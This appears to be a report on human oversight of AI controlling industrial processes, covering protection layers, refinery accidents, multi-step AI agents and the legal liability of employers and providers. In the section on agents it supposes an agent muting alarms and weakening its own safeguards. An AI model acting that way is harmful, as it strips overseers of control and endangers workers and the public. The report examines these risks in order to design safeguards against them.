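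Five hours is far longer than the gas operator's 20 minutes, so lack of time was not the main problem. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists several other failures. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The screens did not give operators the overview of the process they needed. People tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

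The operators needed a way to discover that the valve reading was wrong, such as a display that compared the liquid entering a vessel with the liquid leaving it. More monitoring would probably not have solved these problems, because the screen they were already watching was misleading. They also needed a rule for when to stop investigating, such as a company requirement to shut a unit down if a vessel keeps filling for a set number of minutes and nobody can explain why. Like the winter settings in Case B, this rule would let operators make the plant safe without first finding the cause.

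An AI assistant might not have done better. If it had taken the valve's reported position as true, it could have recommended actions that made matters worse, and its recommendations could have been clearer than the 275 alarms. An assistant that checked the reported position against the flow might have found the contradiction early. A company that buys such a tool should test it with plausible but wrong instrument readings.

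### Layers of protection and a shared sensor

An overseer is one layer of protection among several, and engineers estimate the combined effect by multiplying the probabilities that each layer fails. In a gas network, the equivalent of an automatic trip would switch the governors to a safe setting when the pressure falls too low. Suppose the AI recommends or sets a dangerous pressure once a year, the operator misses one such error in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100:

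1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

That is one accident every 1,000 years, but a company with 50 such networks would expect one every 20 years.

Without the trip, the company would have an accident every 10 years, and even an operator who missed only one error in 100 would allow one every 100 years. Human oversight alone is rarely reliable enough for a dangerous process. Assuming that operators miss only one error in 10 already expects a lot of them, and it is reasonable only if they have a clear alarm and enough time.

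Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, but one fault can make them all fail. If a pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, the AI does not raise the pressure, the operator's screen looks fine, and a trip connected to the same sensor never acts. The next table shows how the average time between accidents depends on how many of the AI's dangerous outputs the stuck sensor causes, assuming it always misleads the operator.

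| Dangerous outputs caused by the stuck sensor | Trip uses the same sensor | Trip has its own sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 91 years | 917 years |
| 1 in 10 | 10 years | 526 years |
| All | 1 year | 100 years |

If the sensor causes one dangerous output in 10, sharing it with the trip makes accidents about a hundred times more frequent than the simple calculation gives. Giving the trip its own sensor removes most of the problem and is probably a better investment than any amount of operator training.

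The operator also needs a source of information that doesn't pass through the AI. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, such as vibration or temperature readings, and against their own senses. In a chemical plant, someone can walk over and check a gauge. In a gas network, a technician may need 40 minutes to drive to the governor, which is too slow for a 20-minute fault, so the company needs a second pressure reading on the screen.

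Maintenance can also weaken the layers. If the trip is out of service for 5% of the year, its overall chance of failing rises from 1% to about 6%, and the company can expect an accident every 170 years instead of every 1,000. The risk is higher still if engineers tend to disable the trip during repairs, when the AI is also more likely to make mistakes. The AI should therefore return to fixed settings whenever the trip is unavailable.

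### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery flooded with hydrocarbons while workers were restarting a unit. The resulting explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a summary by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The accident, like the one at Milford Haven, did not involve AI.

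In principle, operators had several ways to learn that the level was too high. But according to an article from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, the level indicator was wrongly calibrated, a redundant high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass, a window for reading the level directly, was dirty. Another alarm went off about ten hours before the explosion. According to an EHS Today report on an early briefing by the investigators, the indicator then showed the level falling back towards normal for almost six hours while the tower was flooding to 120 feet or more.

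The indicator, alarm and sight glass in this accident were separate devices, so the shared-sensor calculation doesn't fully explain it. If each had failed independently one time in 10, all three would have failed together only one time in 1,000. Their common weakness was poor maintenance. A company that tolerates one broken instrument will probably tolerate several, so installing more of them gives less protection than it would if they failed independently. IChemE's article recommends tracking the share of the plant's running time that equipment spends in a failed state. A gas company could do the same for its pressure sensors, its trips and the button that switches off the AI.

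The best opportunities for oversight at the BP refinery came well before the tower flooded. In preliminary findings from October 2005, investigators concluded that the refinery should not have started up the tower while its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were malfunctioning. They also found a history of abnormal start-ups with high liquid levels and pressures, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*. A review of those start-ups could have revealed the recurring problem. Someone doing a pre-start check could also have stopped the start-up that led to the explosion, if they had the authority to delay production.

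The equivalent for the gas AI is a short list of conditions for switching it on. The AI should not control a district whose main pressure sensor, low-pressure alarm or trip is faulty. Software can enforce this rule, and a manager who wants an exception should have to ask someone outside production.

According to CSB (2005), everyone who died was in or around work trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the release. Moving the trailers would have protected those people regardless of what the operators did, much as keeping pedestrians out of the aisle would protect them in Case A.

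The automatic protection worked as intended, but it led to disaster instead of a safe state. The relief valves opened and protected the tower from high pressure, but the liquid went to a drum with a stack that was open to the air. The drum overfilled and the liquid shot out like a geyser, according to CSB's digest of the investigation. Before relying on a trip to catch an AI's errors, a company has to trace where the gas or liquid will end up.

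The operators' failure to notice a flooding tower was only part of what went wrong in the accident. The CSB's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), lists human factors as one of four key issues, alongside safety culture, regulatory oversight and the measurement of process safety.

### AI agents that act in many steps

The gas AI in Case B makes one kind of decision repeatedly, whereas an AI agent can carry out a whole task. To prepare part of the network for a repair, for example, an agent might lower one pressure, raise another, redirect the supply and mute the alarms that the work would set off. Each step could look reasonable on its own, but together they could leave a district dependent on a single pipe with its alarm switched off.

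Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 20 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 18%. If a person or an automatic check catches nine out of ten mistakes in time to correct them, the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls to about 2%. Reviewing only the finished job may be too late.

Asking the operator to approve every step would overload them as much as approving every gas schedule. The operator would also see the steps one at a time, which makes a dangerous combination hard to recognise. Approving the whole plan in advance is better, but an agent may change its plan when a valve sticks or a reading is unexpected. For AI that actively updates control logic, CISA recommends using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the system to trigger human intervention. In the repair example, the agent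 could pause before closing a supply route, before any step that is hard to undo, and whenever it departs from the approved plan.

Agents also leave the operator less time to respond. If an agent takes one step a minute and makes a mistake in the first, it will have taken several more steps when the operator notices the mistake after five minutes. The operator then has to work out which step was wrong. If that adds four minutes to the diagnosis in Case B, the response takes 21 minutes, which is too late.

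Stopping an agent is more complicated than stopping an AI that only adjusts a setting, because an agent stopped halfway through a task may leave the network in a condition nobody planned for. Undoing the steps automatically could be worse, because a crew may already have opened the pipe that the agent would refill. The task therefore needs several points where the agent can stop and leave the network stable, and the stop button should take it to the nearest one. If that would take too long, the operator must be able to take over immediately, with an on-screen list of what the agent has already changed.

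The agent should not have permission to weaken its own safeguards. It may propose muting an alarm or changing a trip limit, but a person should make the change from a separate account. CISA recommends logging an AI's decisions under a different identity from those of users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the operator or the agent closed a valve.

Many newer agents use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to CISA, such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, partly because they can generate plausible but false information. CISA also notes that engineers usually build some randomness into them, so the same inputs can produce different answers.

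Models have improved much since the agencies wrote this, so their argument about invented information is probably weaker now. Their argument about randomness matters more for a safety function. Engineers test a trip by simulating a dangerous reading and checking that the trip acts. If an agent might respond differently to the same reading on another day, passing the test once proves much less. An agent also can't provide an independent layer of protection against its own mistakes, however capable it is. For both reasons, the case for a separate, simple trip remains strong.

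Agents could still make oversight easier. An agent that gathered the relevant readings and suggested a cause might cut the gas operator's diagnosis from six minutes to two, more than doubling the time to spare. But the suggestion could be wrong for the same reason as the original setting, particularly if both rely on the same sensor. In a 20-minute emergency with no crew at work, the operator should return to the winter settings first and read the agent's explanation afterwards.

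## When must an employer compensate someone harmed by AI it deployed?

In Germany and the United States, employers rarely owe damages to their own injured employees, because accident insurance pays instead. A British employer owes damages if it or one of its staff was negligent. A French employer must fund extra compensation if it knew, or should have known, about the danger and did too little. In all four countries, people who don't work for the company can generally sue it, though they must usually prove fault. These rules apply whether or not the AI Act treats the system as high-risk.

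### The employer's basic duties

The European Union's workplace safety directive, *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), makes employers responsible for safety "in every aspect related to the work". They keep this responsibility even if they hire outside safety experts, and even though workers have their own duty to take care. In Case A, the warehouse company therefore can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a dealer configured the camera or that the driver should have looked round.

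Employers must assess the risks, including those from their choice of equipment, and adjust their precautions as circumstances change. An assessment of the forklifts should cover what happens when the camera misses somebody, and the company should revise it after a near miss or a major software update. When employers give someone a task, they must consider that person's capabilities, so a driver with poor hearing may need a warning light as well as a tone. Employers must also adapt work to the individual to reduce monotony, which is difficult when the job is to watch an AI that rarely fails.

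Employers must give workers safety training when they start, when they change jobs, and when the employer introduces new equipment or technology. The training must be in working hours and free to workers, and the employer must repeat it if necessary. Employers must also consult workers about new technology and anything else that may substantially affect safety.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) adds rules on work equipment, which it defines as any machine, apparatus, tool or installation used at work, including a forklift with a camera. The employer must choose equipment that suits the conditions on site, so a camera that works well in a bright hall may be unsuitable for a dim cold store. Instructions must cover foreseeable abnormal situations and, where appropriate, lessons from experience. The employer must also make workers aware of dangers from equipment near them,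 even if they never use it, so it should tell pedestrians in the warehouse that the camera can miss them.

An annex sets minimum requirements for equipment that no EU product law fully covers. The employer must choose control systems that take account of the failures expected in use, and each work station needs a control that can bring the equipment to a safe state. If a driver's direct view is too poor for safety, the vehicle needs devices that improve visibility.

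### Why the directive doesn't settle who pays

A company can breach these duties without owing an injured worker anything, because the EU leaves compensation to its Member States. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). British law requires employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Commission argued was too weak. It argued that employers were responsible for any harmful event at work, whether or not they had been negligent. In its view, the only exceptions were those that the 1989 directive lets Member States make for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control and for exceptional, unavoidable events.

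The Court disagreed. The directive creates a general duty of safety "without specifying any form of liability", and the option to make exceptions does not imply that employers must otherwise pay regardless of fault. The Commission had also failed to show that no-fault liability was the only way to improve safety.

On the extent of the employer's duty, the Court held only that the Commission had not explained or proved its case, so it did not endorse weighing lives against money. The United Kingdom had argued that employers must show a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice needed to avoid it, and that its courts ignore the employer's finances. Trade unions still feared the ruling's effect on workers' protection, and ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007) overstates the ruling by describing it as accepting that financial considerations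 can limit the duty.

Whether the injured worker in Case A receives damages therefore depends on the country. To compare four countries, suppose the warehouse company employs the worker and the truck breaks their leg. Drivers had reported two earlier occasions when the camera missed somebody, but the company changed nothing.

### Germany: insurance first, then recourse

In Germany, a statutory accident insurer pays for an injured worker's treatment and part of their lost earnings. The worker doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and their own carelessness doesn't reduce the benefits. Employers alone finance the scheme in the commercial sector, according to the labour ministry (BMAS) page *Statutory accident insurance*. In return, the insurers "absolve employers of their liability", according to their umbrella organisation, DGUV.

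Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) interpreted this employer immunity broadly in *Ersatz eines Personenschadens* (2019), when it rejected a claim by a nurse who had slipped on the way into a care home and broken an ankle. The nurse wanted at least €10,000 for pain and suffering, the difference between sick pay and normal wages, and the earnings a spouse had lost by running the household. The court held that immunity covers every civil claim for personal injury, even where the insurance doesn't fully compensate the loss. It does not cover damage to property.

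An employer loses its immunity if it caused the accident intentionally or on certain insured journeys, such as the commute. Intent is hard to prove. The employer must have wanted the accident or knowingly accepted that it would happen, according to a ruling summarised by the legal publisher Haufe. The intent must also extend to the injury itself, according to another Haufe page. A warehouse operator that ignored two reports probably hoped that nothing would happen, so its employee still could not sue.

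The company may still have to pay the insurer. If someone protected by immunity caused the accident intentionally or through gross negligence, the insurer can recover its costs through a recourse claim, up to the amount the worker could have claimed without the immunity. LG München II's *Grob fahrlässiger Verstoß gegen Unfallverhütungsvorschriften* (2024), a regional court judgment, sets a high standard for gross negligence. The breach must be objectively serious and personally inexcusable, and the person must have ignored what would have been obvious to anyone.

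In that case, a company was gluing carpet in a cellar with highly flammable adhesive while a gas heater burned in the next room and the windows were shut or only tilted open. An explosion badly burned a floor layer and a school pupil on a work placement. The managing director knew the glue was dangerous but gave no safety instruction beyond telling one of the two not to smoke. The court ordered the company and the director to pay the insurer about €138,000, plus future costs, and did not reduce the sum for any carelessness by the victims. The defendants appealed.

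A second case is closer to AI oversight, because the company had good rules that nobody enforced. Konradi (2023), in *Nichtverhindern des aktiven Umgehens von Sicherheitsvorkehrungen an einer Maschine*, describes a printing press whose safety doors somebody had tampered with so that it ran at production speed with the doors open. It ran this way for at least a year, until an unskilled worker lost several fingers while cleaning it. The company's risk assessment required the safety devices to be intact whenever the press ran, and it required regular checks. The regional court in Stuttgart still found gross negligence, and the appeal court said it intended to dismiss the appeal. In the appeal court's view, the company should have specified how often and how to check the devices. It did not matter whether the managers had ordered the tampering.

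By that reasoning, a note in the risk assessment that "drivers monitor the camera" would not protect the warehouse. Ignoring two reports of missed pedestrians could well be gross negligence, since anyone can see that a forklift can kill. If the camera had passed its tests and this was its first known miss, the insurer would have a much weaker case.

According to a Hamburg ruling published by DGUV, the upper limit on the insurer's recourse includes the damages for pain and suffering that the worker would have received without the immunity. Suppose the insurer spends €200,000, and the worker could otherwise have claimed €150,000 for financial losses and €40,000 for pain and suffering. The insurer can recover up to €190,000, although the worker receives nothing for pain and suffering.

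### France: what the employer should have known

In France, too, a social security fund pays fixed benefits for a work accident without proof of fault, and the employee normally can't sue for more unless the employer committed an inexcusable fault (*faute inexcusable*). The French supreme court, the Cour de cassation, redefined the term in asbestos cases in 2002. An employer commits this fault if it knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take the measures needed to protect the worker. The fault must be a necessary cause of the accident, but it need not be the main one.

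A worker who proves inexcusable fault receives a higher pension, plus compensation for losses such as pain. The fund pays both and then recovers the money from the employer. The worker therefore gains from a successful case, unlike under German recourse.

The two earlier reports would matter a great deal in a French court because they show that the company knew the camera could miss people. A company that never read its near-miss log would hardly do better, since it should have known. The Labour Code presumes inexcusable fault if the victim or an elected staff representative had already reported the risk that caused the accident. A forklift driver's report does not trigger this presumption when somebody else is hurt, unless the driver is an elected representative. Workers who notice an AI system failing would therefore be wise to tell their representative as well as their manager.

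### The United Kingdom: negligence and defective equipment

British employees can sue their employer under ordinary negligence law. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal Co v English* (1937), the House of Lords held that employers must take reasonable care to provide competent staff, adequate equipment and a safe system of work. This duty is non-delegable, so an employer that pays a specialist to configure its cameras remains liable if the specialist does the job carelessly.

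The employee in Case A would probably win because of the two ignored reports. Without them, the claim would be harder to win. A company that chose a well-tested camera, set sensible speed limits and trained its drivers may have taken reasonable care, even though somebody was hurt.

The Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 partly solves this problem. If a defect in equipment provided by the employer injures an employee, and the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the Act treats the employer as negligent too. The employee does not have to identify the third party. The Act responded to cases in which workers injured by badly made tools could not recover damages from an innocent employer or trace the manufacturer.

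The Act says that equipment "includes any plant and machinery, vehicle, aircraft and clothing", but does not mention software. Courts have read "equipment" broadly, and the House of Lords has accepted both a ship and a paving stone. The omission of software may hardly matter for the forklift, because the truck is a vehicle and faulty software can make it defective. Software on its own is harder to classify. If a cloud service sends a wrong pressure to the gas network in Case B, the company could argue that it received a service rather than equipment, and that its pipes and governors worked perfectly. The employee could reply that the control system as a whole is plant. The employee's argument seems better where the software directly controls the equipment, and weaker where it only advises a person.

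Even if the Act applies, the employee has to prove that there was a defect and that somebody was at fault. No camera detects everybody, so failing to detect one person isn't enough to prove either. An expert might have to show that the developers trained or tested the model without an obvious group of people, such as workers crouching beside a pallet.

Since 2013, British employees have generally been unable to claim damages for a breach of workplace safety regulations alone, though the breach can still be evidence of negligence. Most employers must carry liability insurance, so the injured person can normally collect what the court awards.

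### The United States: the exclusive remedy

American workers' compensation varies by state, but the basic arrangement resembles Germany's. An injured worker receives medical care and part of their wages without proving fault, but gets nothing for pain and suffering and can't sue the employer for negligence. Lawyers call this bar on suing the exclusive remedy rule, and it is why claims after robot accidents often target the manufacturer. When a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, his family sued the company that built the system.

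The main exception is intentional harm, which states define differently. Some require a deliberate intention to injure. In others, including New Jersey, an employer can be liable if it knew that injury was substantially certain, although courts apply this test strictly. If a camera had already missed twice, an accident was possible, perhaps likely, but probably not substantially certain.

Ohio presumes that an employer intended to injure if it deliberately removed an equipment safety guard. The state's supreme court held in 2012 that such a guard is a device that shields the operator. The camera protects pedestrians, so the presumption would probably not help the worker in Case A, even if the employer switched the camera off to stop false alarms.

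Employers can also lose their immunity by failing to buy the required insurance. Texas lets most private employers opt out of workers' compensation, but their employees can then sue for negligence, and the employer can't argue that the worker was partly to blame.

| Country | Without proof of fault | When the employer pays more | Would two ignored reports be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Accident insurance, with nothing for pain and suffering as such | To the worker, only for intent or on certain journeys; to the insurer, also for gross negligence | Not for the worker; quite possibly for the insurer |
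| France | Fixed benefits from social security | If it knew or should have known of the danger and did too little | Probably |
| United Kingdom | State benefits for some industrial injuries | If it or its staff were negligent, or a third party's fault made the equipment defective | Probably |
| United States | Workers' compensation under state law | Mainly for intentional harm, which states define differently | Probably not |

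### How poor oversight becomes legal fault

Bad oversight can help to establish the fault that each legal system requires, except in a German employee's claim against their employer, which requires intent. The victim must also show that better oversight would have prevented the harm, which depends partly on how quickly the accident happened.

At 3 m/s, even a well-trained driver could not have stopped for a worker who appeared 4 metres ahead, so a claim based on lack of training should fail. The better claim is that the company allowed that speed next to a blind corner. At half that speed, an alert driver could have stopped in time. Lack of training then becomes a plausible cause if the driver was waiting for the camera to beep because nobody had explained that it can miss people.

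Failure to follow the manual is often the easiest failing to prove, because the manual sets out what the company should have done. For example, the instructions might require cleaning the lens every shift, but the warehouse has no cleaning record for three months. The manual is weaker evidence against the employer if its instructions are impossible to follow, though buying equipment that the company can't use as instructed may itself be careless.

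Staffing matters more in Case B, where two extra alarms could make a lone operator respond too late. If the company had cut the night shift from two people to one, an injured person could use the rota and the alarm log to show that a second operator would probably have acted in time. The company could point to drills in which a single operator coped.

Lack of authority is harder to find in the records. The written procedure may let the operator switch off the AI, while everyone in the control room knows that the last person who did so received a warning. After the Stuttgart case, the written procedure is unlikely to help a German employer much. If the operator lost six minutes trying to reach a manager for permission, the phone records could be decisive.

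Restarting a machine also requires care. Konradi (2024), in *Regressansprüche bei Vernachlässigung von Kontrollpflichten im Gefahrenbereich*, describes a supervisor who locked the door of a safety cage and restarted the machine while a fitter was still inside. The supervisor claimed to have returned after a few minutes, shouted a warning and seen nobody. The court in Itzehoe considered this grossly negligent even if true, because the supervisor had seen the fitter enter and should have made sure the cage was empty. It is unclear whether an "area clear" message from an AI person detector would be enough. Where a mistake could kill, it is safer to also count people as they leave.

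As these examples show, logs can hurt an employer in court, but it would usually be a mistake for a company to stop recording near misses. Drivers can still testify about what they saw, and French and British courts also ask what the employer should have known. Records can also help a careful employer by showing that it investigated each report and slowed the trucks down.

### Does a breach of Article 26 give a right to damages?

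Deployers' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet, so no court can have awarded damages for breaching them. These duties probably won't cover the forklift camera, so the dispute mainly concerns systems like the automatic gas AI and software that rates workers.

The argument for a direct claim is that Article 26 exists partly to protect people's health, safety and rights. German law awards damages to someone harmed by the breach of a rule meant to protect people like them, and a duty to appoint a competent overseer looks like such a rule. EU law also sometimes supports private claims. In *Muñoz* (2002), the European Court of Justice let a fruit trader enforce an EU regulation on quality standards against a competitor in a civil court, although the regulation provided no such claim.

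However, the AI Act gives people a right to complain to an authority but no right to compensation, whereas the EU's data protection regulation expressly provides one. The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which suggests that it did not expect the Act to provide for compensation. The proposal, which the Commission has since abandoned, would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a deployer's failure to follow the instructions caused the AI's harmful output. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, the Court held that EU rules can aim to protect patients without themselves making a negligent inspection body liable to them, and that national law decides whether it is liable.

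*Schmitt* seems the better guide, because the AI Act, like the medical device rules in that case, relies on public supervision. National courts will probably treat a breach of Article 26 mainly as evidence of negligence, though German courts could go further for the duty to appoint a competent overseer. Failing to keep logs for six months is less likely to lead to damages, since it doesn't injure anyone by itself.

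The distinction would make little difference to a German employee with a broken leg, because employer immunity covers all civil claims for the injury. It could matter a lot to a bakery that loses a day's production when the gas pressure drops. German negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, but a victim can sometimes recover them by claiming breach of a protective rule. The bakery would still have to persuade a court that Article 26 is meant to protect its profits as well as people's safety, which is doubtful.

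### Contractors and agency workers

Employer immunity may not apply if the person the forklift hits works for another employer. In Germany, whether it applies depends on what that person was doing.

According to Haufe's *Arbeitsunfall. Schmerzensgeld. Haftungsbeschränkung*, a person who injures someone from another firm can be immune from liability if the injured person was working like an employee of the business where the accident happened. An agency picker who works alongside the permanent staff fits this description well, but a visiting auditor does not.

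The second route to immunity is a "common workplace", which Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) explained in *Anspruch der gesetzlichen Unfallversicherung gegen in Österreich ansässigen Beklagten aus Arbeitsunfall* (2025). An electrician from an Austrian firm was loading a tool cabinet onto a lorry with a telescopic loader at a German building site. The lorry driver, who worked for a haulier, signalled to him to lift it again so that anti-slip mats could go underneath, and the cabinet toppled onto the driver. The court held that immunity requires people from different firms to cooperate consciously, even if only through gestures. Being on the same site at the same time is not enough. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not checked for a binding decision on the victim's insurance.

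A delivery driver who helps to load a lorry in Case A may therefore be unable to sue the forklift driver, while one who is hit on the way to the toilet probably can. This form of immunity mainly protects individuals who work together. The appeal court thought it would also have blocked a claim against the electrician's employer, but the Federal Court did not have to decide that. A claim based on the company's own failings, such as a dangerous layout, may be more likely to succeed.

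Agency work can still cause disputes. DGUV reports on an agency worker who fell 7 metres through a skylight while installing solar panels, a day before the safety nets were due. The appeal court treated the hiring company as immune but allowed the insurer's recourse claim for gross negligence. The Federal Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back.

France gives agency workers extra help by presuming inexcusable fault if they do a job with particular risks without having received the enhanced safety training that the Labour Code requires. Many US states, by contrast, extend immunity to both the agency and the company that directs the work.

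The 1989 European Union directive requires employers who share a site to coordinate their precautions and inform one another of the risks. They must also ensure that workers from outside firms have received appropriate safety instructions. A warehouse operator would breach the directive if it explained the limits of its cameras only to its own staff.

### Neighbours, customers and relatives

Employer immunity does not protect the gas company in Case B from claims by its customers or neighbours. If its AI sets the pressure too high and an explosion injures a family, they can sue. Under German law they do not have to prove fault, because the owner of a gas pipeline is strictly liable for injuries caused by escaping gas, with exceptions such as force majeure. Whether the company is liable then depends little on how well anyone oversaw the AI.

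The strict rule probably doesn't apply when the pressure is too low, because an elderly customer who falls ill in an unheated flat is harmed by the absence of gas. The customer would then have to prove fault, so the details of oversight matter again, including the rota, the alarm log and the operator's authority to return to the winter settings.

Relatives can have claims of their own even when the victim was an employee. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that an employer's immunity does not cover relatives' claims for psychological injury caused by the shock of a work accident, according to a summary by DGUV. A warehouse operator could therefore owe damages to an injured employee's spouse even if it owes the employee nothing.

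### When an employee makes the mistake

The company may also have to pay for an overseer's mistake. Under British, French and US law, an employer is generally liable to outsiders for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. A British employee can also rely on this rule when a colleague causes the injury. If the gas operator ignores a clear alarm, the company pays for the resulting harm, whatever happens to the operator.

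Germany's general rule is more favourable to employers. They can avoid liability for an employee's wrongful act if they prove that they selected and supervised the employee carefully, or that the harm would have occurred anyway. Training records and test results for overseers could provide proof of that care. The exception does not apply to duties the company owes under a contract, so customers may find it easier to get compensation than passers-by.

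An AI system is not an employee, and these rules do not treat its errors as somebody's negligence. If the operator did everything a competent person could do and the AI still caused harm, the victim has to show that someone else was at fault, perhaps the company for giving one operator too many districts. Otherwise, the victim can rely on strict liability where it exists, or sue the maker. An employer that appoints an overseer who can't realistically intervene may defeat a claim based on the overseer's mistake, but only by supplying evidence that the employer itself was at fault.

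### Fines and prosecutions

Authorities can punish an employer even where the worker can't sue. In Britain, failing to ensure employees' safety so far as is reasonably practicable is a criminal offence. The United Kingdom told the European Court of Justice that criminal liability deters employers more than damages do, because they can insure against damages. Under sentencing guidelines in force since 2016, fines can reach £10 million for a large company in the worst cases, and more for a very large one.

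In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old agency worker at the car parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, entered a robot cell with colleagues to clear a fault that had stopped the line. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died the next day. The US safety regulator, OSHA, proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking a safety rule and causing her death. The court fined the company $500,000, the maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate.

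The rule that Ajin broke requires companies to cut off a machine's power and lock it before anyone works inside its danger zone. It dates from 1989 and applies equally to robots that run on a learned model and robots that repeat a fixed program. Prosecutors only had to show that the company had let people enter the cell while the robot could still move. They did not have to explain why it moved.

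## When is the provider liable, and how is the cost divided?

Under EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026, a worker injured by a defective AI product can claim compensation from its provider without proving that anyone was careless. An overseer's mistake generally doesn't reduce what the provider owes the worker. National law determines whether the provider can then recover part of the money from the employer. So a provider that is 60% responsible for a €1 million loss may bear €600,000 or the full million, depending on the country.

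The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for defective products. Its recitals count providers under the AI Act as manufacturers. Software is now a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, or is supplied as a subscription service. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

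### Which products and countries the new rules cover

The directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or go into service there, after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, whenever the accident happens. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new directive originally started a day later, so products supplied on 9 December would have come under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

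Delivery to a dealer counts as reaching the market, so if the maker delivers a forklift to its dealer in November 2026 and the warehouse buys it in March 2027, the old rules probably apply. Each forklift seems to count separately, whereas the AI Act's grace period covers an entire model.

A worker hit by an older forklift can still claim under the 1985 rules, because a forklift is a physical product and bad software can make it defective. But the worker can't use the new directive's rules that help claimants with evidence. Someone harmed by a gas AI bought by the company as a cloud service in 2025 has a weaker case, because it was never settled whether software alone was a product under the 1985 rules.

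Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that any substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. This is probably too broad for updates, because under the recitals an updated product counts as new only if the update substantially modifies it. A bug fix shouldn't meet that test, but an update that turns a warning camera into an automatic brake might.

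Each Member State has to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. At least four have finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, according to Reed Smith, and Germany, which published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In Sweden, the responsible parliamentary committee backed the bill in November, but its proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). At the start of November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted 13 countries without significant reported progress, including France and Spain.

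If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a worker there normally can't rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a worker who loses out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

The directive does not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland must implement it. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI as products there too. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission will probably publish its final report in late 2027.

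### Who can claim, and from whom

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and resulting financial losses such as lost wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work.

Suppose the truck in Case A breaks a worker's leg and wrecks a sorting machine worth €200,000. The worker can claim for the leg and for a private phone broken in the fall. The employer can't claim for the machine and has to rely on its purchase contract or ordinary negligence law instead. The same applies to a compressor that the gas AI ruins.

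An accident insurer that has paid the worker can bring the worker's claim against the provider if national law transfers that claim to the insurer. In Germany the provider will therefore often face an insurer in court, alongside or instead of the injured person.

The worker can sue both the truck maker and the company that made the defective camera. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable too. A dealer is normally liable under these rules only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the dealer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's bill would also require distributors to prove that they were not negligent.

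An employer can also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. Evonik Oxeno built the models for its own plants, so it may be strictly liable if a defect in the models injures a neighbour.

The gas company in Case B could be strictly liable even if it bought its AI, because gas is a product under the directive. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made an electricity network operator pay for appliances damaged by a power surge. The court treated the operator as the manufacturer of the electricity it delivered because it had transformed the voltage. A company that reduces gas pressure for household use does something similar, so if its AI sets the pressure too high, a court might treat the gas as defective.

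### When an AI system is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the public at large is entitled to expect, so the provider can't defend itself by showing that this driver knew the camera was unreliable.

If the purpose of a product is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a camera that detects pedestrians is very similar. However, one missed pedestrian does not prove a defect, because courts must consider all the circumstances. People can expect the camera to recognise an adult standing in good light a few metres away, but they may not be entitled to expect it to react to someone who was behind boxes until the last half-second. The provider's advertising can raise the expected level of safety.

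Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the public can expect the camera to detect a crouching worker, a warning in the manual that it may fail to do so won't exempt the provider from liability.

The provider of the advisory gas AI might argue that it supplies only information, which is not a product, but this argument looks weak. The European Court of Justice accepted a similar one in 2021, in a case about harmful health advice printed in a newspaper. However, the recitals exclude the content of media files and e-books while naming AI systems as software, and a wrong pressure recommendation comes from running the software.

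### Learning, updates and changes by the employer

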